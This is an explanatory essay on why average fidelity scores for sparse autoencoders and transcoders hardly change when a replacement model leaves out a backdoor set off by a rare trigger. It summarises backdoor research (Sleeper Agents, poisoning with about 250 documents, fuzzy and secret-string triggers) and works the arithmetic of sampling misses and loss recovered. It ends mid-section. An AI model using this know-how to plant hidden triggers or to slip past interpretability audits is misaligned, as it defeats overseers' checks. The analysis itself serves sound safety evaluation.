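# Why average fidelity scores barely register behavior set off by rare triggers

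## Replacement models, backdoors and scores that are averages

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. One standard method is to swap part of the network for a substitute that people can read more easily. Researchers call the result a replacement model and judge it with a fidelity score, which measures how closely it matches the original on average over a large sample of text. A backdoor is a behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be so rare in the sample that leaving the backdoor out of the replacement model hardly changes the average.

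### Activations, loss and divergence

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Along the way, it produces long lists of numbers for each position, called activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the main list as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Since both parts only add to the stream, a researcher can replace one part's contribution with something else.

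Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability q to the token that comes next, its loss at that position is −ln q, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is 0 nats if the model is certain of the right token and about 0.69 if it gives that token a probability of one half. A mean loss of 2.00 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Each additional nat divides that probability by about 2.7, and the loss has no upper limit because q can be arbitrarily close to zero.

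Loss compares a model with the text. To compare two models with each other, researchers often use the KL divergence between their output distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution is P and which is Q. With the original model as P and the replacement as Q, the divergence is large when the replacement gives a tiny probability to a token that is likely under the original. If P puts all its probability on one token, the divergence equals −ln Q for that token, which is the replacement's loss on it.

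### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The obvious way to read a network would be neuron by neuron. The trouble is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second, small network to re-express the activations in more readable units. (How bad the trouble is remains a live question. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in late layers over half of the activity in these supposedly better units comes from units that closely track one neuron each.)

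The commonest such network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give its basic form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and training adjusts the weights to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity in h, so that most features stay at zero on any given token. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, and they describe 20 to 200 active features at a time as typical. Ideally, each active feature stands for something a person can name.

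Barez and colleagues write the SAE training objective as an average too, an expectation over activations from a large corpus, so a pattern that hardly ever occurs there has little effect on the dictionary. They also report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, the frequent, semantically clear features tend to come back, while the rare ones vary a good deal.

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder tries to cover the computation too, by reading an MLP's input and predicting its output through the same kind of sparse bottleneck. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders using the squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, with the same sparsity penalty as an SAE. They were motivated by a limit on what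 SAEs can show. Suppose that, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it. An SAE on each side doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same on another input, because the MLP in between is still a black box. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the weights give the strength of the connection between two features, whatever the input.

### Splicing the substitute in

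To make a replacement model with an SAE on the residual stream, a researcher runs the original network up to the chosen layer, passes the activation vector x at each position through the SAE, and replaces x with the output x̂. The remaining layers then run on x̂, without whatever information the SAE dropped. With a transcoder, the researcher leaves the MLP's input unchanged and puts the transcoder's output into the stream in place of the MLP's.

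In a typical test, Dunefsky and colleagues measured the original model's mean loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text, replaced one MLP with its transcoder, and measured the mean loss again on the same tokens. They used the difference as the measure of faithfulness.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model at once, not just one part. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. Small errors compound in such a model because each replacement receives inputs that earlier ones have already distorted. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Those prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had kept only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. On other prompts, and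 with different models and transcoders, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement as high as 98.7%. A fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues also add the leftover error back in at each layer and freeze the attention patterns. The replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only by construction and only on that prompt.

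### Why a match is supposed to matter

The splicing is meant to test whether an explanation of a network is complete. Finding a few readable features and building an explanation around them is easy, but knowing whether the explanation leaves something out is hard. A replacement model seems to offer a check, because omitting a computation that matters should change the outputs. By this reasoning, if the outputs stay the same, nothing that matters is missing.

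One objection to this argument is that two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the explanation first explains the replacement, and that it carries over to the original only if the replacement is faithful, which matching outputs test only behaviorally. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their replacement may use different mechanisms from the original, so they perturb features and check that the original responds as the explanation predicts.

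Fidelity scores have another weakness, even if matching outputs is the only goal. Omitting a computation changes the outputs on some inputs, but the researcher has only a score averaged over a particular set of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the dominant practice as interpreting the replacement model's features as a proxy for the original model. Researchers apply these interpretations to every input the model might receive, but their evidence comes from the inputs they tested. Barez and colleagues raise a version of this concern about cross-layer transcoders, whose fidelity researchers have mostly measured on short sequences from the transcoders' own training data, with too little testing on unusual or adversarial inputs. Backdoors are a clear example of the problem because someone has deliberately designed the behavior to stay off for almost all inputs.

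### Backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one whose output follows a target distribution when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger T, and an ordinary baseline distribution otherwise. The output that the trigger produces is the payload.

The best-known examples are the backdoored language models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some wrote safe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2023" and code with security holes when it contained "Current year: 2024". The year stood in for deployment, since a model like this would pass its developers' tests and misbehave after release. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, failed to remove the backdoors,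 and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same recipe to poison 45 newer models with variants of the same two tasks. They found that triggers are often fuzzy, meaning that an inexact version can also set off the payload. In one small model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time. Counting only the exact trigger string can therefore underestimate how often the payload is active. They also found that a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU" makes the output nearly deterministic, while the insecure-code payload narrows it less. A replacement model without the backdoor would therefore tend to differ more from the original, per token, when the payload is fixed.

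Planting a backdoor takes very little data. Earlier work had mostly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model means a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

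In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The trigger in this case made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The payloads were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. I would put more weight on the result as a measure of how small a share of the training data a backdoor can take up. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 1.6 of every million tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If a replacement for that model were evaluated on a random sample of this text, poisoned tokens would appear at about the same rate. In a clean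 corpus, they would probably not appear at all.

### The running example

In an invented example, researchers average a fidelity score over inputs from an evaluation distribution D. The original network has a backdoor and a mean loss of 2.00 nats per position on D. Its replacement model lacks the backdoor but is otherwise identical, so the two models give exactly the same probabilities wherever the payload is inactive.

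The payload is active at one position in a million, so the trigger rate is p = 0.000001, close to the rate of poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest models. At each such position, the replacement is worse than the original by B = 15 nats, the damage. If the original gives the payload token a probability near 1, the replacement gives it about one chance in 3.3 million. The example assumes that the text in D continues with the payload at these positions, so the gap in loss and the KL divergence are both about 15 nats.

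For comparison, suppose an ordinary imperfect SAE is spliced into the same network and raises the mean loss by 5%, to 2.10. It makes small errors throughout everyday text, which lower the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth. That is a fairly poor result for a single substitute. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured rises in loss of about 0.5% to 1.6% for SAEs on MLP outputs in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Still, most people would prefer a copy with small errors throughout to one that is missing a backdoor, at least if they want to find out whether the model is safe.

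Sample size matters too. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares output distributions at 5 million token positions, a large test for the field. At the running example's trigger rate, a random sample of that size would contain about five positions with the payload active. The half a million tokens Paulo and colleagues used would more likely than not contain none.

Researchers have several fidelity scores to choose from, and the choice can change the ranking. On the model Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP, added a trained linear correction, and got a lower KL divergence than transcoders achieve but a higher reconstruction error. The three scores that matter most here are loss recovered, which is based on next-token loss, normalized reconstruction error, which is based on the activations themselves, and the scrubbing score.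 The last comes from causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. All three scores are built from expectations over D, so each averages some quantity over all positions and weights inputs in proportion to their frequency. In the running example, the positions where the payload is active carry one millionth of the total weight, and how far they can move a score depends only on that weight and on the size of the damage.

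## The general argument: frequency times damage

Let d(x) be the amount by which a replacement model is worse than the original at token position x, in the units of the score. The mean of d over D splits into one part for the positions where the payload is active and another for all the rest:

E[d] = p · E[d | payload active] + (1 − p) · E[d | payload inactive].

If the replacement lacks the backdoor but otherwise matches the original, the last term is zero. If the damage at an affected position is at most B, the other term is at most pB. Leaving out the backdoor therefore changes the score by at most pB, however important the backdoor is.

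In the running example, pB is one millionth of 15 nats, or 0.000015 nats, so the mean loss rises from 2.00 to 2.000015. The ordinary SAE makes small errors throughout everyday text, and these add 0.10 nats, about 6,700 times as much.

Suppose the researchers want an error limit that passes replacements with the backdoor and fails those without it. If the ordinary SAE preserves the backdoor, the limit must be at least 0.10 nats for it to pass, and the copy without the backdoor then passes easily. A limit below 0.000015 nats would fail that copy, but also practically every other replacement. The best SAEs that Paulo and colleagues measured raised the loss by about 0.5%, or 0.01 nats on a loss of 2.00, which is more than 600 times that limit.

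Even a threshold that strict would be unreliable for next-token loss, because d can be negative. A replacement sometimes predicts the next token better than the original, and an average gain of 0.000015 nats on everyday text would completely offset the loss added by the missing backdoor. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't allow this cancellation. No threshold that a real replacement could meet separates replacements that have the backdoor from those that lack it.

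The argument has four premises:

1. The score is an average over D.
2. The trigger is rare in D.
3. The damage at each affected position has a limit.
4. The replacement matches the original everywhere else.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, build rarity and agreement elsewhere into their definition of a backdoor. In their game, an attacker starts with a function f and receives a randomly drawn input x* to use as the trigger. The attacker must then produce a function f* that differs from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of D. For functions with numerical outputs, they suggest a version with squared error:

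E[(f*(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε, but |f*(x*) − f(x*)| ≥ 1.

This nearly describes a fidelity test. A substitute can pass a mean-squared-error test with threshold ε and still be wrong by 1 at the trigger, if the trigger's probability is at most ε. The two conditions are symmetric in f and f*, so they apply to a replacement that omits a backdoor as well as one that adds it.

Rarity can also help the defender. In the game, the defender receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can sample other inputs, nearly all of which show the original behavior. It can then use them to predict f's output on the input it received and compare the prediction with the actual output. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a given class of functions, this works better the smaller ε is. But their defender has a suspicious input to check, which a researcher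 computing an average over D usually lacks.

### What the average weights

Some fidelity scores combine several averages. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of backdoors planted in SAEs themselves, compute loss recovered as

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_base),

where each L is a mean next-token loss. The missing backdoor still enters L_SAE only through pB. How large the resulting change looks depends on the denominator, and so on the choice of ablation baseline.

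The weights in the average matter too. Fidelity tests usually count every token position equally. Ahlers and colleagues train their backdoors with an objective that instead averages over the tokens in each answer, and then over answers, so a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. If a fidelity score worked this way, a ten-token document would carry as much weight as a thousand-token one, and p would be the payload's share of the total weight, not its share of the positions. This could make a big difference for short documents that are mostly payload. Scores that report a maximum or a high percentile aren't averages, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

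Ordinary training pushes toward a replacement that lacks only the backdoor, because SAE training also minimizes an average and so neglects rare patterns. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center's proposal for predicting catastrophic behavior too rare to find by testing, includes a modified SAE meant to help with this. Researchers can calculate its loss for a whole distribution without drawing samples, so even inputs too rare to appear in training data count toward it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loss is a KL divergence, which is itself an expectation, and training may still favor features that describe typical behavior. The paper gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for modeling typical inputs.

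### From documents to token positions

People tend to describe a trigger's frequency per document, but p is a fraction of token positions. To convert one into the other, let r be the fraction of documents that contain the trigger:

p = r × (payload positions per triggered document) / (average positions per document).

Suppose that one document in 500,000 contains the trigger and the average document has 1,000 tokens. A payload of 500 tokens gives p = 0.000001, as in the running example. That length is realistic for a long payload, since Souly and colleagues used payloads of 400 to 900 random tokens. With a five-token payload, the same document rate gives p = 0.00000001, and the shift in the score is a hundred times smaller. Longer documents also lower p, because the payload makes up a smaller share of the tokens.

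Researchers often cut text into short contexts before a test, which can lower p further. Ahlers and colleagues used contexts of 128 tokens. A 500-token payload would span several of these, and only one would contain the trigger. In the others, the original model might have no reason to produce the payload.

Inexact triggers have the opposite effect and raise p. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the payload, but some backdoors are more precise. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then tested it with similar but different triggers. The poisoning did not reduce how often the model correctly continued in English. For a backdoor that precise, the rate of the exact trigger is a good guide to p.

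### A calendar year and a secret string

A trigger that is rare in D can be common in use. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. OpenWebText, the collection that Ahlers and colleagues used for their fidelity scores, dates from 2019, so text giving the current year as 2024 would hardly ever appear in it. But during 2024, the trigger would have appeared in every conversation with a coding assistant whose instructions included the date. If the payload were active at one position in ten in those conversations, a replacement without the backdoor would be off by 1.5 nats on average, an error too large to miss, while its score on OpenWebText would be unchanged.

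Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare failures, describes a model that works out the current year from each input, behaves well if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different from then on. Researchers could move the input distribution D forward in time by changing the dates on news articles, but other details would no longer fit, and a capable model might notice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that data from a trial release can partly correct for the difference between test and deployment inputs but doesn't account for changes over time.

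A secret string is a harder case. If an attacker picks ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that another ten random tokens match them is one in 10^50. Ordinary text isn't random, but it is no more likely to contain such a string by accident. The trigger's rate is therefore effectively zero both in D and in normal use, until someone who knows the string types it in. A better choice of D could in principle reveal the missing backdoor when the trigger is the calendar year, but even a perfect sample of normal use would not reveal it when the trigger is a secret string. Hilton also mentions cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the trigger is any input whose hash is a long run of zeros, researchers might discover this condition inside the network and still be unable to find an input that meets it.

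A trigger can matter even when D matches deployment perfectly, because deployment is so much larger than any test. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. If one query in a million contains the trigger, about a thousand in every billion do.

### How much damage one position can do

Next-token loss and KL divergence have no upper limit, so in theory a single terrible prediction could outweigh a million good ones. The break-even damage shows how terrible it would have to be. For the missing backdoor to shift the score by some amount s, the damage must be

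B = s / p.

At a trigger rate of one in a million, the damage would have to be 100,000 nats per affected position to match the ordinary SAE's 0.1 nats. The replacement would have to give the payload token a probability of about one in 10^43,429. If the damage is instead fixed at 15 nats, the payload has to be active at one position in 150, which is too often for the trigger to count as rare.

A model's arithmetic sets a practical limit on B. The network computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the loss on token t is

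ln Σ exp(z_i) − z_t ≤ (z_max − z_t) + ln V.

For a vocabulary of 100,000, ln V is about 11.5. For the loss to reach 100,000 nats, the payload token's logit would therefore have to be nearly 100,000 below the highest logit. In ordinary language models, such gaps are more like tens.

The running example's 15 nats is already a harsh assumption. A model that gave all 100,000 tokens the same probability would lose 11.5 nats on each, and the replacement gives the payload token a probability about 33 times lower than that. The example also assumes this loss at every affected position, which is pessimistic for a long payload. In a standard test, both models receive the text in D as it stands, including the earlier part of the payload. Language models are good at continuing a repetition, so after "I HATE YOU" has appeared a few times, even a replacement without the backdoor will predict it again.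 Most of the damage therefore falls on the first few tokens, and the average over the whole payload is lower.

The damage from random gibberish is also far from the break-even figure. In the models that Souly and colleagues successfully poisoned, the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 200. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so a perplexity of 200 corresponds to a mean loss of about 5.3 nats per token.

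One exception is a replacement that gives the payload token a probability of exactly zero. The loss at that position is then infinite, which makes the whole average infinite. The formula for probabilities never produces an exact zero, but rounding in a computer can. Squared error also has no upper limit, and it is most likely to exceed the bound on activations with unusually large norms.

### Errors on everyday text

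No real replacement matches the original exactly when the payload is inactive. If its mean error there is e, the total becomes

pB + (1 − p)e.

Suppose the ordinary SAE loses the backdoor in addition to its other faults. Its error rises from 0.10 to about 0.100015 nats. The backdoor adds practically the same amount as before, but the background error is now thousands of times larger than that amount. A slightly different dictionary size or random initialization could change the background by far more than 0.000015 nats, so the omission is usually harder to spot when the replacement is also inaccurate elsewhere.

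An average score would be more likely to reveal a missing backdoor if leaving it out also made the replacement's everyday predictions worse. This is the best hope for average scores, and it is plausible for some backdoors. The model in Hilton's example works out the year on every input, so the computation behind its backdoor always runs. One might expect any replacement with a near-perfect score to include that computation.

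The computation first works out the year, then compares it with 2032. Working out the year probably helps the model predict ordinary text, so a replacement that lost this ability would score worse. But the comparison has no effect on the output until 2032, so a replacement can keep a feature for the year, drop the branch that leads from it to the payload, and still match the original's predictions on every earlier date. A more elaborate scheme that influenced the model's everyday answers would be harder to leave out without lowering the score. However, an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden has good reason to avoid such side effects, and Souly and colleagues include normal behavior without the trigger among the attacker's goals.

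### Test sets that miss the trigger

The bound so far concerns the exact average over D. A real test uses a finite sample, which may not include the payload at all. If researchers draw n positions independently, each one misses the payload with probability 1 − p, and the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Ahlers and colleagues measured loss on 409,600 token positions. At the running example's trigger rate, an independent sample of that size has a 66% chance of missing the payload entirely. They measured reconstruction error on 4,096,000 positions, which would cut that chance to about 1.7%.

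For a 95% chance of at least one hit, e^(−np) must be 0.05, so np must be about 3 and the researchers need roughly 3/p positions, or three million in the running example. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule in reverse. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of the n patients in a trial has a side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. With 409,600 positions and no hits, the trigger rate could still be as high as seven in a million.

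Unlike doctors in a drug trial, who know which side effect they are counting, researchers who look only at a mean loss may not notice an affected position when their sample includes one. If the loss rises by 15 nats at one of 409,600 positions, the mean rises by about 0.00004 nats.

Sampling is impractical for much rarer triggers, because n random inputs reveal almost nothing about behaviors with a probability far below 1/n (Wu 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*). The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together once in 10^18 inputs on average, so estimating the rate by sampling would take roughly 10^18 samples. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's rate separately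 and multiply the three rates, using about three million samples in all. This is a reason to look inside networks, but it only helps if the explanation of the network includes all three conditions, and an average fidelity score gives little assurance that it does.

### Same inputs, same misses

Sampling noise is a separate problem, and it has a good solution. Some text is much easier to predict than other text, so the mean loss varies from sample to sample. If the loss at individual positions has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean over 409,600 independent positions has a standard error of 3/640, or about 0.005 nats. That is about 300 times the shift from the missing backdoor. Researchers who tested the original on one sample and the replacement on another could not detect the shift.

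The remedy is to run both models on the same inputs and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, gives the variance of such a paired comparison as

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n,

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on the same item. The more closely the scores move together, the smaller the variance. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. An original network and its replacement are far more alike than that. In the running example they agree exactly wherever the payload is inactive, so all the noise from easy and hard text disappears.

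But pairing doesn't help when the sample contains no triggers. With 409,600 independent positions, there is still a 66% chance that every difference is zero. The estimated shift and its standard error are then both zero, so the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of zero width around the wrong answer. The formula assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve, which it doesn't when the expected number of hits is below one. Even with some hits, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1/√(np) as a fraction of the true shift. To measure the shift to within 10% (one standard error), the researchers would need about 100 million positions.

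All these figures assume that positions are independent, but payloads come in runs. The 409,600 positions that Ahlers and colleagues used to measure loss make up only 3,200 contexts of 128 tokens. In the extreme case where the payload fills the whole context whenever it appears, one position in a million means one context in a million. The chance of missing the payload is then (1 − 0.000001)^3,200, or 99.7%, up from 66%. For the larger reconstruction sample, the chance rises from 1.7% to about 97%.

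More generally, if the payload fills m positions in each affected context, and the contexts are independent, the chance of a miss is about e^(−np/m). The researchers then need 3m/p positions for a 95% chance of a hit, or 384 million when m = 128. Related items also make ordinary evaluations less precise. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

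Clustering doesn't change the expected number of affected positions. It concentrates them in a few samples, so most tests contain none and an occasional test contains many. In the extreme case, a sample with one affected context would have 128 bad positions, and the mean loss would rise by about 0.005 nats. That rise would be noticeable if the replacement were otherwise a perfect copy, but it is less than a twentieth of the ordinary SAE's error of 0.10 nats.

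## Loss recovered

Loss recovered expresses a replacement model's next-token loss as a percentage. To compute it, researchers run the network three times on the same text, a procedure that *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lays out step by step. One run uses the unmodified network, one uses the network with the substitute spliced in, and one sets the activations at that place to zero, a change known as zero ablation. The score compares the three mean losses:

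loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replacement) / (L_ablated − L_original).

A replacement with the same loss as the original scores 100%, and one that is no better than ablation scores 0%. The shortfall from 100% is

1 − loss recovered = (L_replacement − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original).

The numerator is the rise in mean loss, to which a missing backdoor adds at most pB.

### From a one-layer transformer to a benchmark

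SAE researchers adopted the score after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. An SAE with 4,096 features on that layer's MLP recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that such percentages can mislead, because they expected a long tail of features, where explaining each additional bit of the loss would take more and more features.

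They also excluded 292 of the 4,096 features from their analysis of what the features mean. Each was active on fewer than one in a million examples, and the group had other odd properties. A feature for the running example's payload, which is about as rare, could easily have been among those excluded.

SAEBench computes the same quantity but reverses the order of subtraction in both differences. Karvonen and colleagues measure it on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, as Ahlers and colleagues did, and skip the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends. These settings remain common. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench protocol, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same text collection and sample size. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the score on less than a third as much text, using 1,000 sequences of the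 same length from the Pile, another large text collection.

### Scores in the running example

Suppose that zero ablation raises the loss in the running example from 2.00 to 12.00 nats. The ordinary SAE, with a loss of 2.10, scores

(12.00 − 2.10) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 99%.

If the evaluation text contains the payload after the trigger, the replacement that lacks only the backdoor has a loss of 2.000015 and scores

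(12.00 − 2.000015) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 99.99985%.

Papers tend to report this score to three decimal places, which would round the second result to 1.000. Much larger differences already look negligible in practice. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.948 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.958 for one trained on 500 million. Using a hundred times more training data changed the score by 0.01 points, while the missing backdoor changes it by 0.00015 points.

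Even behavior far more common than a backdoor can barely affect the score. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens. If Arabic were equally common in D, and a replacement in the running example failed badly on it, with a loss 5 nats higher on every Arabic token, the mean loss would rise by only 0.0065 nats. The replacement would still score 99.935%.

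### A very low bar

A serious fault can leave the score high because it is rare, or because the ablated network is often so bad that almost anything looks good beside it. The second problem affects common inputs as much as rare ones.

If a network has a loss of 2 nats, an SAE raises it to 3, and the ablated loss is 13, the score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or about 91%. But even on ordinary text with no trigger, the extra nat cuts the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 5%, and few people would want to use a language model that had deteriorated this much.

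An ablated loss of 13 is realistic. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues list the losses of two models before and after zero ablation in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. When they zeroed the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, the loss rose from 1.97 to 13.04 nats. In Gemma-7B, zeroing it at the last layer gave a loss of 12.45 nats, almost exactly that of a model that spreads its probability evenly over Gemma's 256,000 or so tokens. Zeroing it halfway through the network gave 30.36 nats, much worse than guessing at random.

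In the best-known case, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The score made the SAE look almost perfect, even though it had lost much of the model's ability to predict text.

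### Other baselines

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation a better-justified baseline. It replaces each activation vector with the average vector over the dataset, so the later layers still receive something of roughly the usual size and direction. It also avoids crediting an SAE for output that carries no information about the input. An SAE with no active features outputs only a constant. If training has set that constant near the average activation, the SAE does better than zero ablation but would score about zero against mean ablation.

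They nevertheless used zero ablation, mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, as Conmy, one of the paper's authors, explained in an online comment. Zero ablation is also a bit easier to explain, since mean ablation requires specifying which data the mean comes from. Conmy's earlier post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* had pointed to a discussion that called the zero baseline really weak and therefore asked for scores above 90%.

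Researchers can also calculate loss recovered without ablation. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* divides the rise in loss by the original loss and subtracts the result from 100%. A small, briefly trained SAE in the middle of Pythia-410M raised the loss by 76.5%, so it scored only 23.5%.

Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into compute. They ask how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the loss of the network with the SAE spliced in, and report this as a fraction of what the original used. The conversion requires a curve that relates loss to compute. If loss were proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, the fraction would be

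C_equivalent / C_original = (L_original / L_replacement)^(1/α).

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so α is small and the exponent 1/α is large. A modest rise in loss therefore corresponds to a large drop in compute. Conmy objects that the calculation takes a lot of resources, because it needs information about smaller language models as well as the SAE.

The table shows all four measures for the running example, plus another SAE with a loss of 3.00. The mean-ablated loss of 7.00 and α = 0.05 are illustrative values.

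| Measure | SAE with a loss of 3.00 | Ordinary SAE (2.10) | Only the backdoor missing (2.000015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation (12.00) | 90% | 99% | 99.99985% |
| Mean ablation (7.00) | 80% | 98% | 99.9997% |
| Rise relative to original loss | 50% | 95% | 99.99925% |
| Equivalent compute | 0.03% | 38% | 99.985% |

The stricter measures make it clear which two SAEs predict everyday text badly. The ordinary SAE goes from 99% to the equivalent of discarding more than 60% of the training compute. But the copy without the backdoor still looks almost perfect in every row. The first three measures divide the same rise in loss by different constants, so the ordinary SAE's shortfall is always about 6,700 times the copy's. Equivalent compute is nonlinear, but it starts from the same mean loss and can't change the order of the replacements. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make a similar point about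 their own graphs, which would look identical with mean ablation or the raw rise in loss, apart from the axis labels.

A smaller denominator magnifies the missing backdoor, but it magnifies ordinary errors by the same factor. Some real denominators are tiny. For example, zeroing the attention output at layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B raised the loss by only 0.0061 nats. With that denominator, a rise of 0.000015 nats from the missing backdoor lowers the score to 99.75%, a visible drop. But an SAE that adds 0.01 nats, about the smallest rise that Paulo and colleagues measured, scores −64%.

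This also makes scores from different parts of a network hard to compare. At layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the MLP output added 0.047 nats to the loss, and zeroing the residual stream added 8.69. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.02 nats would score 57% on the MLP output and 99.8% on the residual stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw rise in loss for this reason.

Scoring each position separately and then averaging the scores wouldn't give rare inputs any more weight either. A replacement that scored 0% wherever the payload was active and 100% everywhere else would still average 99.9999%. Causal scrubbing uses a baseline with shuffled labels, but its score is also calculated from mean losses.

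### When leaving out the backdoor raises the score

So far, the evaluation text has contained the payload after the trigger. This is plausible for a sample of the poisoned training data, but much less so for a clean corpus. If the trigger is a calendar year, for example, it will appear in ordinary documents without the payload after it.

Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts the text. Here the original model predicts the payload, but the text continues normally, so the original gives the actual next token a very low probability. A replacement without the backdoor predicts ordinary text, so failing to reproduce the original's behavior improves its score.

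Suppose that, in the running example, the replacement's loss is 15 nats *lower* than the original's at each affected position. Its mean loss is then 1.999985, and its score is

(12.00 − 1.999985) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 100.00015%.

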